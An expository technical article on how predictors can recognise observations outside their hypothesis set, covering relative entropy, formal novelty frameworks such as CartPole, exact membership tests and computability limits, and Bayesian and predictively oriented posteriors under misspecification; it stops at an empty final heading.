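# How a predictor can recognise observations that fall outside its hypothesis set

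## Hypothesis sets and the ways an observation can fall outside them

Novelty detection is the task of recognising, from data alone, something that existing knowledge does not cover. In statistics and machine learning, that knowledge often takes the form of a hypothesis set, which is a fixed collection of possible sources of the data. Each source, or hypothesis, is specified precisely enough to give every outcome a probability. A predictor is a program that receives observations one by one and uses them to choose among the hypotheses in its set or to forecast what comes next. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) defines the predictor's task as either finding the best hypothesis in its set or ruling out every one. Ruling out every one is harder to build in, because a program that ranks a fixed list will always put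 something at the top.

For example, a predictor might consider only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads with probability 0.2 or with probability 0.8, when the coin is actually fair. After five heads and five tails, the likelihood of each hypothesis, which is the probability it gave to the observed tosses, is 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵, or about 0.0001. The tosses therefore don't favour either hypothesis over the other. The fair-coin hypothesis, which is not in the predictor's set, would have given the same ten tosses a probability of 1/1024, about nine times as high.

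Log loss puts the same comparison on a scale that adds up from toss to toss. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis gave to what happened; with logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Under the 0.8 coin, heads costs 0.32 bits and tails costs 2.32. Fair tosses bring both equally often, so the average is 1.32 bits per toss, and by symmetry the 0.2 coin does no better. A forecast of one half would cost exactly 1 bit. The gap of 0.32 bits is the relative entropy from the true source P to the hypothesis Q:

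D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)], summed over the outcomes x.

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

A hypothesis set that contains the true source is realizable, or well-specified in the vocabulary of Feder and Polyanskiy (2021), in *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification*. A set that lacks it, like the pair of coins, is misspecified. Researchers usually grade a predictor by its regret, which is its loss minus the loss of some benchmark, but regret does not reveal whether the set is misspecified. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, use the best hypothesis in the set as the benchmark. The expected regret is then D(P‖Q) − D(P‖P*), where Q is now the predictor's own forecast and P* is the hypothesis nearest to the truth. Subtracting the benchmark's loss removes the part of the predictor's loss that would have indicated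 misspecification. For example, a predictor that has settled on the 0.8 coin loses 1.32 bits per toss, but so does the best hypothesis, so its regret is zero. For one standard family, bell curves with an unknown centre, Feder and Polyanskiy proved that total regret is asymptotically the same whether or not the set contains the truth.

### Impossible, improbable or disputed

People use the word novelty for three situations that call for different remedies.

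An observation can be impossible under every hypothesis. Suppose the coin lands on its edge. Both hypotheses divide all their probability between heads and tails, so the edge has probability zero under each and the log loss is infinite. More generally, Vituri and Feder state that if the true source produces symbols to which every hypothesis gives probability zero, the relative entropy from the truth to the nearest hypothesis is infinite. An exact membership test can rule out the whole set after a single such observation, with no risk of a false alarm as long as the toss is recorded correctly. But the test can't detect the problem until such an observation occurs, which could take thousands of tosses if the coin lands on its edge only once in 6,000. A Bayesian predictor must also reserve some probability for unforeseen outcomes, because its updating rule would otherwise divide by zero when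 one occurred.

The fair coin instead produces data that are possible under every hypothesis but improbable under all of them. In 100 tosses, the probability of exactly 50 heads is about 8% for a fair coin and about 1.6 in 100 billion for either hypothesis. No single toss rules out either hypothesis, and the relative entropy is finite. A small probability is not suspicious in itself, because even the most probable sequence under the 0.8 coin, 100 heads in a row, has a probability of only 2 in 10 billion. A predictor can therefore compare the log loss with the loss each hypothesis would typically incur on data it generated, or it can place bets that pay off only if the whole set is wrong. With either method, the evidence accumulates gradually and some chance of a false alarm always remains.

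Finally, the hypotheses can disagree. Imagine a program that learns the weight above which a parcel costs extra. It has seen a 2 kg parcel go at the ordinary rate and a 5 kg parcel at the higher one, so every cut-off between those weights still fits. These cut-offs give conflicting answers for a 3 kg parcel. The true cut-off may well be among them, but the program lacks the data to identify it, so the sensible response is to abstain or ask for the answer. Disagreement is a poor test of misspecification, though. The two coins give different probabilities of heads even when one of them is the coin in play, and they agree that the edge will never come up.

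In many applications, nobody can write the hypotheses as explicit probabilities. Learned boundaries around familiar examples, classifiers that reject unknown classes, and out-of-distribution scores for neural networks are attempts to recover some of these abilities without explicit probabilities.

### Relative to a set, a moment and a measure

Prijatelj and colleagues describe novelty informally as "something that is unknown to another thing at a moment in time". The other thing may be a predictor's hypothesis set or an evaluator's record. In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues give the example of a mass spectrometer, which may be new to a diabetes patient but routine for the doctor who uses it. They conclude that novelty is a relation between an environment and an agent, and count a feature of the environment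 as novel when the agent cannot derive it from its existing knowledge. Novelty also depends on the moment because knowledge changes. Once the predictor has added "edge" to its list of outcomes, the next such landing is rare but no longer novel.

The measure of difference is easier to overlook, but someone has to decide what kind of difference counts and how much of it. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.79, a hypothesis set containing only 0.2 and 0.8 is technically misspecified. But the relative entropy to the nearer hypothesis is about 0.0004 bits per toss, and few users would want an alarm for that. Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *AI Autonomy*, show that the kind of difference can matter as much as the amount. A tiger is an absolute novelty for an agent that has never seen one. A deer in a crowded city street is a contextual novelty, because the agent knows deer and streets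 but gives the combination a very low probability. A chief executive's salary is far from everyone else's in the company, but it is not a novelty if the agent already knows about it.

### Three spaces, two thresholds and a regret

*Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) is the most systematic attempt to make all these choices explicit. Its framework separates three spaces. The world space holds the full state of the environment. A perceptual operator, which covers sensors and any processing outside the agent, maps each world state to a point in the observation space, usually with loss of detail. The agent space holds the agent's internal states. A recognition function takes the current observation and the previous internal state and returns a new internal state and an action. An agent may, but need not, have internal states in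 which it judges the world to be novel.

Outside the agent stands a complete record of the world states so far, which only an all-knowing observer could consult. Two dissimilarity functions compare a new state with that record, one in world space and one in observation space, and each has its own threshold. The definitions follow directly:

- A state is a **world novelty** if its world dissimilarity to every state in the record exceeds the world threshold.
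- It is an **observation novelty** if the same holds for the observation dissimilarity and its threshold.
- It is an **agent novelty** if the agent fails to map the observation to any of its internal states, or maps it to one reserved for novel input.

Regret is a separate measure of how much worse the agent's action was for the task than the best available action. Specifying the spaces, functions and thresholds produces a particular theory of novelty for a particular task. Boult and colleagues deliberately give no method for generating novelties, because they argue that any list of worlds and permitted transformations is itself a closed world.

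The worked example is CartPole, a standard control problem in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. The world state includes gravity (9.8 by default), the force of a push (10), any sideways force on the cart (0), and the length and mass of the pole. The agent observes only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step it simulates both pushes and picks the one that should leave the pole nearer to upright. The agent is close to optimal in the default world, but it never revises the physical constants in its simulation.

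Boult and colleagues measure the dissimilarity between two worlds by prediction error, because a plain distance between world states would depend on the units. They start both worlds from the same observed state, apply the same action, and take the squared distance between the resulting states, averaged over the states that the agent meets in the altered world. This error grows as the push force or the sideways force moves further from the value used in the agent's simulations. However, the agent balances the pole as well as before under reasonable changes in gravity, push force or pole length, even though all its simulations now use a wrong constant. It fails only when these changes are extreme, for instance when a push is too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it immediately throws the pole out of bounds. A sideways force lowers performance steadily, and once it exceeds the push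 force, no policy can keep the pole up.

The reason is that the agent has to decide which way to push. A force from the left requires more pushes to the left, so an agent that ignores it pushes the wrong way. Stronger gravity makes a leaning pole fall faster but does not change which way the agent should push.

| Change to CartPole | World differs | Observations differ | Optimal non-adaptive agent suffers |
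|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate change in gravity or push force | yes | yes, as prediction error | hardly |
| Sideways force on the cart | yes | yes, as prediction error | yes |
| Change to a second cart that the agent cannot see and that touches nothing | yes | no | no |

Being novel, being noticeable and being harmful are thus separate properties, and a detector for one can be useless for another. In the framework, a change that does almost no harm is a managed novelty, one that never reaches the observations is imperceptible, and one that the agent fails to register is ignored. A faux novelty is an alarm or an odd observation when the world has not changed, such as after a transmission glitch.

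How well the CartPole result generalises depends on the agent and the size of the change. In earlier experiments cited by *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), raising gravity from 9.8 to 250 roughly halved the average performance of a controller trained with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. Vicco Zarate and Vicco (2026), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory*, tested an agent that stores working policies together with the physics in which each succeeded. At a gravity of 11.15, its detector classified the physics as Earth's in all 30 runs, and the agent scored 490 out of 500, the same as on Earth. At a gravity of 50, the detector matched the physics to no known world in any of the 30 runs, and the score fell to 367. The detector also confirmed an average of 16 changes per run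 at that gravity, although the physics had changed only once.

A change can also do harm when an agent sees evidence of it but fails to recognise it. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) altered the computer environments of agents built on large language models, for example by making read-only a directory that an earlier successful attempt had written to. On one set of 140 task pairs, the success rate of GPT-5.5, which did best on the unaltered tasks, fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. The average over seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. The agents often saw evidence of the change but still failed to diagnose it. These figures do not measure how often changes do harm, because Singh and colleagues kept only changes that broke a strategy known to work.

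### What later versions changed

The 2021 framework gave no method for setting its thresholds, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to build a detector. Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) concede this in *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, along with the framework's failure to account for random variation. They add a dissimilarity function with 64 separate measurements inside the agent, and set the thresholds using extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large and small values. They ran 3,000 ordinary trials and fitted a curve to the 100 most extreme values of each measurement. The more extreme a new value would be even among those 100, the more suspicious the system considers it. In blind tests by a separate team, the system detected many of the "nuisance" novelties and nearly all of the others.

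Nuisance novelties are cases where the regret computed from the world and the regret computed from the observations disagree. For example, an agent that receives only positions and velocities cannot see the colour of the cart, so a score that rewards reporting a new colour penalises every agent alike. Goel and colleagues use "nuisance" for a novelty that neither helps nor obstructs the task. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2024), a book Boult and Scheirer edited for a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, extends the approach to image classification, handwriting, text and the game of Monopoly.

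Prijatelj and Scheirer, who both worked on the original, have since simplified it with Ireland. They replace the three spaces with one general building block made up of a set of possible states, a measure of dissimilarity and a record of past observations. The world, observation and agent become separate copies of this block, linked by functions. In the simplest case, the measure has only two values, and an item is novel if it isn't in the set of known items.

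## Checking membership exactly: the indicator function

When observations contain no errors and each hypothesis allows only one sequence of symbols, a predictor can recognise novelty by looking up what it observed in a list. Prijatelj and colleagues start from this case and build the noisy cases on top of it. Their basic tool is the indicator function, in which Xₜ stands for the set of items known at time t:

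1(Xₜ, x) = 1 if x is in Xₜ, and 0 if it is not.

An item x is novel at time t when the function returns 0. The definition uses no probabilities or thresholds, so on a finite list it cannot produce a false alarm or miss a novel item. It specifies the right answer, but a program still has to compute that answer from symbols that arrive one at a time. Most of the theory is about how many symbols this takes and whether the program can ever finish.

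### Two routes to a verdict

Prijatelj and colleagues use the word identification for determining whether an observed string belongs to the known set. A program can do this by verification, finding a member equal to the string, or by exhaustive falsification, finding that every member differs from it. Until it does one of these, membership is undetermined. If the program has ruled out some members but not all, it has partially identified the string, and the remaining members are called the partially identified subset.

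Two theorems state what each verdict requires. Let θ be the observed string, or query, let Θ be the known set, and let ψⱼ be the j-th symbol of a member ψ:

- **Verification:** there is a ψ in Θ such that ψⱼ = θⱼ at every position j.
- **Exhaustive falsification:** for every ψ in Θ there is a position j at which ψⱼ ≠ θⱼ.

The program can confirm that an observation belongs to the set only by matching every symbol against a member, but it can rule the observation out once it has found one differing symbol for every member, which may take only the first few symbols of each. Each string must also mark where it ends, either with a stop symbol or by giving its length at the front, because 01 and 0111 agree on their first two symbols.

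The sample complexity is the number of symbols of the query that the program reads before reaching a verdict. (In learning theory, the term usually means the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy.) The general definition has four settings: the certainty required for verification, the certainty required for falsification, the tolerated mismatch, and a resolution r that limits the program to −log₂ r symbols. In the noiseless case, both certainties are 1 and the tolerated mismatch is 0. Setting r to 0 removes the limit on reading.

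### Walking through a sorted list

Suppose the known set contains 0010, 0111 and 1100, in ascending order, and the query is 0101. The program reads the query from left to right and keeps one known string as its current candidate. If the candidate's opening bits are smaller than the query's, the program moves to the next string in the list. If they are larger, the program stops, because every later string is larger too.

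| Bits read | Query so far | What the program finds | Strings still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The candidate 0010 agrees | 0010, 0111 |
| 2 | 01 | 0010 begins with 00, which is too small; the next candidate, 0111, agrees | 0111 |
| 3 | 010 | 0111 begins with 011, which is too large | none |

The output is (0, 2, 3). The 0 means the query is novel, the 2 is the list position of the last string that still agreed with the query, and the 3 is the number of bits read. The program never reads 1100, because its position in the list rules it out. The fourth bit of the query doesn't matter either, since 0100 and 0101 are both novel.

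The same search can be pictured with a prefix tree, in which strings share a path until they first differ. The query follows the branch for 0 and then the branch for 1. Its next symbol is 0, but the tree has only a branch for 1 at that point.

Prijatelj and colleagues' pseudocode for this search, Algorithm 1, gives a different answer. It reaches the candidate 0111 at the second bit, as above. At the third bit, it enters an inner loop only if the candidate's opening bits are smaller than the query's. Since 011 is larger than 010, it skips the loop, which contains the test for exhaustion. The same happens at the fourth bit, and the procedure returns 1, as if 0101 were a known string.

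The remedy is to put the test after the loop:

```
j ← 1
for i from 1 to the length of the query:
    h ← j
    while j ≤ size of the list and
          first i bits of string j < first i bits of query:
        j ← j + 1
    if j > size of the list or
       first i bits of string j > first i bits of query:
        return (0, h, i)                 # novel
return (1, j, length of the query)       # known
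```

This version returns (0, 2, 3) for 0101. It also fixes two smaller problems by checking for the end of the list before reading another string, and by returning j instead of h for a known item, because h still points to the previous candidate if the program moved on at the last bit. If r limits reading, the outer loop stops at that limit.

Of the 16 four-bit strings, 13 are outside the known set, and because of the misplaced test, the printed procedure accepts nine of those 13 as known. It rejects only 0011, 1101, 1110 and 1111, because in these cases the candidate is smaller than the query at the bit that separates them, so the program enters the loop. The theorems are unaffected because they depend on what comparisons can establish, not on this procedure. Prijatelj and colleagues also provide a version for unsorted sets, which compares the query with each string until the two differ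 and records the longest agreement. It correctly returns (0, 2, 3), though it has to visit all three strings.

### How many symbols a verdict takes

With the corrected procedure, the program reads all four bits to verify each of the three known strings, but needs an average of only 2.9 bits to reject a novel one. It rejects the four novel strings that begin with 10 at the second bit, another six at the third and the remaining three at the fourth.

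If the program has to stop early, it can only report a partial identification. With r = 1/4, it may read two bits, so it cannot distinguish 0101 from 0111. The procedure would return 1, and a novel string would pass as known. Prijatelj and colleagues suggest that the program should instead return all the known strings that agree so far, and prove that some computable function can always produce this subset. A user who receives "0111, on the evidence of two bits" at least knows that the identification is incomplete.

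The count also depends on the order of reading. Reading from right to left, the program needs only two bits of 0101, because the final 1 rules out 0010 and 1100, and the 0 before it rules out 0111. But if the program leaves the third bit until last, it needs all four, since 0101 and 0111 differ only in that bit. Prijatelj and colleagues prove that the sample complexity is an exact number only if the query and the known strings share an accepted encoding, which fixes the order of the symbols, and the program halts for that encoding. They call the sample complexity surely finite if the program halts for every order.

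When nobody knows a good order, the program can compare positions at random. Another theorem gives the resulting distribution for a query and a single known string, both of length L, that differ in K positions. The chance of finding a difference within i comparisons is

P(difference within i) = 1 − C(L − K, i) / C(L, i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The fraction is the chance that all i comparisons fall on positions where the strings agree. For strings of length 10 that differ in 2 places, the first three comparisons all agree with probability 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or 0.47. The chance of finding a difference within three comparisons is thus 0.53.

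In the theorem, i runs from 1 to L − K, and every other value has probability zero. This range is one too short, because the first difference can come as late as comparison L − K + 1, which is also the maximum given in the theorem's own proof. In the example, eight positions agree, and the program may compare all eight before it finds a difference on the ninth comparison. The probability of this is 1/45, or about 2%. The omitted probability is larger when the strings differ in a single place, because that place comes last in one order out of ten.

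On average, the program finds the first difference after (L + 1)/(K + 1) comparisons. With ten positions, that is 3.7 comparisons for two differences and 5.5 for one, while verifying an identical string takes all ten. Recognising an item as novel therefore takes more comparisons when it is a near-copy of a known one. If a string of 1,000 symbols differs from a known one in a single place, the program needs about 500 comparisons on average, and a program that samples only ten positions will miss the difference 99% of the time.

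These figures are for one known string. To recognise a new string, the program must find a difference between it and every member of the set, though a single position can rule out several members at once. Checking the query 0101 against all three known strings takes two bits in a third of the possible random orders, three bits in 42% and four bits in the remaining quarter.

### When the program never returns

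A finite list of finite strings always yields a verdict, but infinite strings and infinite lists can each prevent one.

A hypothesis about everything a source will ever emit is an infinite string, such as 010101... If the source emits 0100, the fourth bit falsifies the hypothesis. But no finite number of matching bits can verify it, since the next one might differ. Prijatelj and colleagues prove that finitely many observations can partially identify an infinite string but never verify it. They use falsification in the sense of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that a single observation can refute a scientific law about all cases, but no finite number of observations can prove it.

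An infinite list of finite strings has the opposite effect. If the program finishes comparing the query with each string before starting the next, it will eventually verify any query that is a member, but it may go on ruling out strings forever if the query is novel. Comparing the first symbol of every known string before moving to the second symbol would be even worse, because the program would never reach the second symbol.

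Prijatelj and colleagues conclude that their procedure halts for any finite query if the infinite list is sorted. This is true if shorter strings come first, since only finitely many strings can then precede the query, but it is false for dictionary order. For example, the strings 0, 01, 011, 0111 and so on are in dictionary order and all begin with 0, so the program would search forever for a query that begins with 1. A complete prefix tree would reject that query at the first bit, because it has no branch for 1, but a program cannot finish building the tree by inserting infinitely many strings one by one.

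| Known set | The query is a member | The query is not a member |
|---|---|---|
| Finite list of finite strings | verified | falsified |
| Finite list of infinite strings | never settled | falsified |
| Infinite list of finite strings, in no useful order | verified | possibly never settled |
| Infinite list of infinite strings | never settled | possibly never settled |

The last row shows a case where exhaustive falsification fails. Suppose a predictor considers the hypotheses that a lamp will fail on day 1, on day 2, on day 3 and so on, but the lamp never fails. Each day of light falsifies one more hypothesis, so every hypothesis is eventually falsified. But on any given day infinitely many remain, so the predictor never rules out the whole set. A prefix tree doesn't help, because it always has a branch for one more day of light.

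### Enumerable sets guarantee only half the answer

Computability theory describes exactly which infinite sets allow which verdicts. It models programs as Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. A set is computable if some program always halts (stops running) with the correct answer to whether a given item is a member. A set is computably enumerable if some program can list all its members, even if it never finishes.

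Prijatelj and colleagues prove that a set is computable if and only if a program can tell all its strings apart and every query has a finite sample complexity, whatever the order of comparison. For a set that is merely enumerable, they guarantee only that a program can verify membership. The program can run the listing and wait for the query, which will eventually appear if it is a member. If the query has not appeared so far, it may be novel or just further down the list.

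The standard example is the set of all computer programs that eventually stop. We can list them by running the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, adding each program to the list when it stops. A program that runs forever never gets onto the list, and Alan Turing's theorem on the halting problem implies that no other method can recognise every such program. Any predictor will therefore fail to recognise some observations that fall outside this set. More data would not help, because the predictor has already read the whole query and what it lacks is a computation that is sure to end.

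If the known set is instead the programs that run forever, a program that stops is a novelty, and the predictor recognises it as soon as it stops. But the predictor can't verify every program in the known set, however long it watches them run.

A program can thus recognise every observation outside a set only if the set's complement, meaning everything outside the set, is enumerable. Enumerating the set itself is not enough. Course notes from Harvey Mudd College describe this as the difference between verifying membership and testing it, and they include the theorem that a set is computable if both it and its complement are enumerable. A program can then test membership by alternating between the two listings, because every query must appear in one of them after a finite time.

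This limit does not affect a predictor with a finite list of finite strings, because every finite set is computable. Many infinite sets are computable too. For example, a program can recognise the strings with an even number of 1s by counting. The limit matters for predictors with very broad hypothesis sets, such as all programs that stop. A broader set is less likely to exclude the true source, but if it does, the predictor may no longer be guaranteed to find out.

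### Novelty in part of a string

Testing the whole string does not show which part of it is new. The position where the program stopped is only a rough guide, because it depends on the order in which the program reads the string. Prijatelj and colleagues propose locating the new part by extracting the same positions from every string and running the membership test on those pieces.

In the example, each bit of 0101 is familiar on its own, because the known strings include both a 0 and a 1 at each position. The last two bits are new as a pair because no known string ends in 01. The first and third bits are also new as a pair because no known string has a 0 in both places. The middle two bits, 10, are familiar from 1100. The novelty is therefore in how the third bit combines with the first and the fourth.

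The search adds no false alarms, because every piece of a known string is in the set of known pieces. But the number of pieces can make the search difficult. A string of 40 symbols has 820 stretches of adjacent positions, which a program can easily check, but about 1.1 trillion selections if the positions need not be adjacent. A program that checks only short pieces can miss the novelty. Suppose the known strings are 000, 011, 101 and 110, and the query is 111. Each pair of positions in the query contains 11, and some known string has 11 in the same two positions, so only the full string is new. The deer in a crowded city street is also a new combination of familiar parts.

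A designer can also choose the positions so as to ignore differences that do not matter. If the third bit recorded only an object's colour, a predictor for which colour is irrelevant could leave that bit out. The query 0101 would then match 0111 and count as known. A broken sensor that fails to deliver the third bit has the same effect, but then the predictor cannot notice what it missed. Prijatelj and colleagues call strings observationally equivalent if the available observations cannot distinguish them. In the framework of Boult and colleagues, the perceptual operator has discarded the difference before it reaches the agent.

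### Encodings, errors and new hypotheses

The exact test compares symbols, not their meanings, so the known set and the observations must use the same encoding. If a program stores dates with the day first and receives them with the month first, it will read 3 April as 4 March. It will then classify some known dates as novel and some novel dates as known. The encoding also affects how useful the output is, even when it is correct. For the query 1010, the left-to-right search returns 1100 as the last string that agreed, although 1100 differs from the query in two places and 0010 in only one. A user who wants the most similar known item needs a separate measure of similarity.

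The absence of false alarms also depends on error-free observation. If 0111 is a known string and one bit flips in transmission, the predictor may receive 0101 and report a novelty. The general definition of sample complexity can accommodate this by tolerating some mismatch, measured for instance by the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions in which two strings differ. But with such short strings, this tolerance hides most novelties. If the predictor accepts anything within one bit of a known string, it will flag only three of the 13 novel strings as novel, namely 0001, 1001 and 1011. Longer strings that lie further apart would make it easier to tolerate errors and still detect novelties.

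The account also covers only recognition. Prijatelj and colleagues suggest that a predictor with a growing set could insert each novel string in its proper place, so that the string counts as known the next time. This only memorises the string. A predictor that adds 0101 to its list has learned that 0101 can occur, but nothing new about what process produced it or what might follow it. The place of the mismatch and the last agreeing candidate are possible starting points for a better hypothesis, but the paper gives no rule for constructing one and leaves that problem to future work.

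The exact test is of little use when the hypotheses are probabilistic. In the two-coin example, the indicator function would return 1 for a fair coin even after a million tosses with 500,000 heads, since either hypothesis could in principle produce that sequence. Prijatelj and colleagues therefore extend the test to check whether a sequence is typical of a hypothesis, not merely possible under it.

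## Bayesian updating and the unforeseen

When hypotheses are probabilistic, the usual way to learn from data is Bayesian updating. The predictor starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive. It multiplies each of these by the likelihood of the data under that hypothesis, and divides by the total so that the results add up to one:

posterior(h) = prior(h) × likelihood(h) / Σ prior(g) × likelihood(g), summed over all hypotheses g in the set.

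The resulting probabilities are the posterior. Because of the division, they only rank the hypotheses against each other and cannot show that the whole set is wrong. If the data were a million times less probable under every hypothesis, the numerator and the denominator would shrink by the same factor and the posterior would not change.

In the two-coin example with equal priors, each head multiplies the odds for the 0.8 coin by 4, and each tail divides them by 4, so the log odds are (heads − tails) × ln 4. Suppose 100 tosses of a fair coin give 54 heads and 46 tails. The imbalance is 8, so the odds for the 0.8 coin are 4⁸, or about 65,000 to 1. This result is not unusual for a fair coin, which gives an imbalance of at least 8, in either direction, in 48% of runs of 100. The tosses are about 19 million times as probable under the fair-coin hypothesis as under the 0.8 coin, but this doesn't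 affect the posterior because the fair coin isn't in the hypothesis set.

More data make the false confidence more common. After 100 fair tosses, there is a 76% chance that the predictor assigns more than 99% probability to one of the two coins. After 10,000 tosses, that chance is 98%, because the typical imbalance between heads and tails grows with the square root of the number of tosses. The imbalance also keeps returning to zero, so over a long enough run the predictor will switch from near-certainty about one coin to near-certainty about the other, and back again.

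Biologists encounter a similar problem when reconstructing evolutionary trees. According to *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution* (2008), a Bayesian analysis of a large dataset can assign increasingly high probability to an incorrect tree when the candidate trees are almost equally wrong. A new prior on branch lengths improved the results.

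### Where the posterior settles

Two equally bad hypotheses are a special case. Usually one is closer to the truth, and the posterior gathers on it. Each observation x changes the log odds of hypothesis Q₁ against hypothesis Q₂ by log [Q₁(x) / Q₂(x)]. If the true source is P, the average change is

D(P‖Q₂) − D(P‖Q₁),

so the odds drift towards the hypothesis with the smaller relative entropy. For a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, the relative entropy is 0.23 bits to the 0.8 coin and 0.43 bits to the 0.2 coin. The log odds for the 0.8 coin grow by an average of 0.2 bits per toss, and in the long run the predictor becomes practically certain of it.

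*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that the posterior can concentrate around the nearest hypothesis, the one with the smallest relative entropy to the truth, even when the set does not contain the truth. The result applies to independent observations from one source and covers infinite sets of hypotheses, such as all smooth curves. It requires that the smallest relative entropy is finite, that the prior gives enough probability to the hypotheses around the nearest one, and that the set is not too complex. The posterior probability of everything beyond a certain distance from the nearest hypothesis then goes to zero, and that distance shrinks as data accumulate, at roughly the best rate possible for a set of that complexity. A narrow posterior is therefore not evidence that the set contains the truth.

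Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior ends up confined to that group, which he called the asymptotic carrier, but may never converge to fixed probabilities within it. The two coins form such a group when the real coin is fair.

Settling on the nearest hypothesis is sometimes good enough. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of fitting a curve to noisy measurements on the assumption that the errors are normally distributed. If the errors have some other distribution, every hypothesis is false, but the posterior can still concentrate around the correct curve, which is the part the user cares about.

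### Bayesian surprise measures a change of belief

A predictor might instead monitor how much each observation changes its beliefs. Itti and Baldi proposed measuring this with Bayesian surprise, which *Novelty or Surprise?* describes as the relative entropy between the posterior and the prior. Its unit is the "wow", which corresponds to a doubling of a hypothesis's probability. Some authors measure it from the old beliefs to the new, as *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) does, and others from the new to the old. The two versions give different values, but both are zero when beliefs stay the same.

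*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* (2025) measures from the new beliefs to the old, which allows an exact split of the predictor's log loss on an observation x:

−log p(x) = D(posterior‖prior) + Σ posterior(h) × [−log p(x | h)].

The first term is Bayesian surprise, and the second is the average log loss of the hypotheses, weighted by the updated beliefs. Suppose the two-coin predictor starts with equal odds on both coins and sees heads. Its log loss is 1 bit, made up of 0.28 bits of Bayesian surprise and 0.72 bits of average loss. If it has instead reached odds of 65,000 to 1 for the 0.8 coin and sees tails, its log loss is 2.32 bits, of which only about 0.00006 bits are Bayesian surprise. A predictor that puts nearly all its probability on the wrong coin barely updates its beliefs after each toss, so a monitor that tracks only Bayesian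 surprise does not detect the accumulating losses.

Large Bayesian surprise is not evidence against the set either. If a predictor starts 99% sure of the 0.2 coin and eventually becomes certain of the 0.8 coin, its beliefs have changed by 6.6 bits, even though the true coin may have been in the set from the start.

The remaining loss reflects both misfit and ordinary randomness. Itti and Baldi illustrate this with a television that shows only static, an example that *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* retells. The first screen of static surprises the viewer. Every later screen is just as improbable, pixel by pixel, but the viewer already believes that the set is showing static and learns nothing more. A detector that reacted to log loss alone would flag every screen.

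The difference also matters when a program chooses its own data. A common method picks the experiment with the largest expected information gain, which is the average Bayesian surprise under the predictor's own forecasts. For a two-coin predictor at even odds, another toss has an expected gain of 0.28 bits. At odds of 65,000 to 1, the expected gain is about 0.00002 bits, so the method would choose other experiments even though the predictor favours the wrong coin. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that a misspecified model does harm both when it selects the data and when it interprets them. They add two criteria to information gain. The chosen data should resemble the conditions in which the model will be used, and they should push the model's errors in the opposite direction to its existing bias. In their experiments, this worked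 better than choosing by information gain alone.

### A posterior that keeps its spread

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues argue in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) that uncertainty should not vanish when no hypothesis can explain the data. Their example is the Hubble tension, in which the standard cosmological model predicts one expansion rate for the universe and astronomers measure another. Collecting more of the same measurements does not make cosmologists more confident in the best-fitting version of the model.

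Their alternative, the predictively oriented (PrO) posterior, follows from a small change to the Bayesian one. Let Q be any way of dividing probability among the hypotheses. The Bayesian posterior is the Q that minimises

Σ over observations of { Σ Q(h) × [−log p(x | h)] } + D(Q‖prior),

while the PrO posterior, in its simplest form, minimises

Σ over observations of { −log [ Σ Q(h) × p(x | h) ] } + D(Q‖prior).

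The Bayesian formula averages the log losses of the individual hypotheses, whereas the PrO formula averages their forecasts first and then takes the log loss of the combined forecast. As data accumulate, the Bayesian formula favours the single best hypothesis and the PrO formula the best combination.

For two coins with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the combined forecast of heads is 0.2 + 0.6w, where w is the weight on the 0.8 coin. Equal weights give a forecast of 0.5, which matches the fair coin exactly, as neither hypothesis can do alone. After 54 heads in 100 tosses, the PrO posterior gives the 0.8 coin a weight of about 56%, whereas the Bayesian posterior gives it 99.998%. PrO models the data as if one of the two coins were picked afresh for every toss. McLatchie and colleagues interpret each weight as the fraction of the data that the hypothesis describes best.

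If the hypothesis set contains the truth, the PrO posterior concentrates on it, much as the Bayesian posterior does. A lasting spread is therefore a sign of misspecification, but the posterior can also concentrate when the set is misspecified. For example, if the real coin lands heads with probability 0.9, no mixture of the two coins gives heads a probability above 0.8, so all the weight goes to the 0.8 coin.

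| Heads probability of the real coin | Bayesian posterior in the long run | PrO posterior in the long run | Forecasts of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | the 0.8 coin | the 0.8 coin | both 0.80 |
| 0.55 | the 0.8 coin | 58% on the 0.8 coin, 42% on the 0.2 coin | 0.80 and 0.55 |
| 0.5 | swings between the coins | half on each | usually near 0.80 or 0.20, and 0.50 |
| 0.9 | the 0.8 coin | the 0.8 coin | both 0.80 |

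The method thus detects a misspecified set only if mixing its hypotheses improves the forecast.

The PrO posterior is also harder to compute. A Bayesian predictor can update its posterior with each new observation and discard the data. McLatchie and colleagues note that the PrO posterior has no simple update rule, so a program that receives observations one at a time has to keep them all and recompute the posterior. In most cases the PrO posterior also has no explicit formula, and programs approximate it with a set of sample points that they move step by step. In *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors*, McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026) have since derived an approximation whose density a program can evaluate at any point.

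### A test that compares the two posteriors

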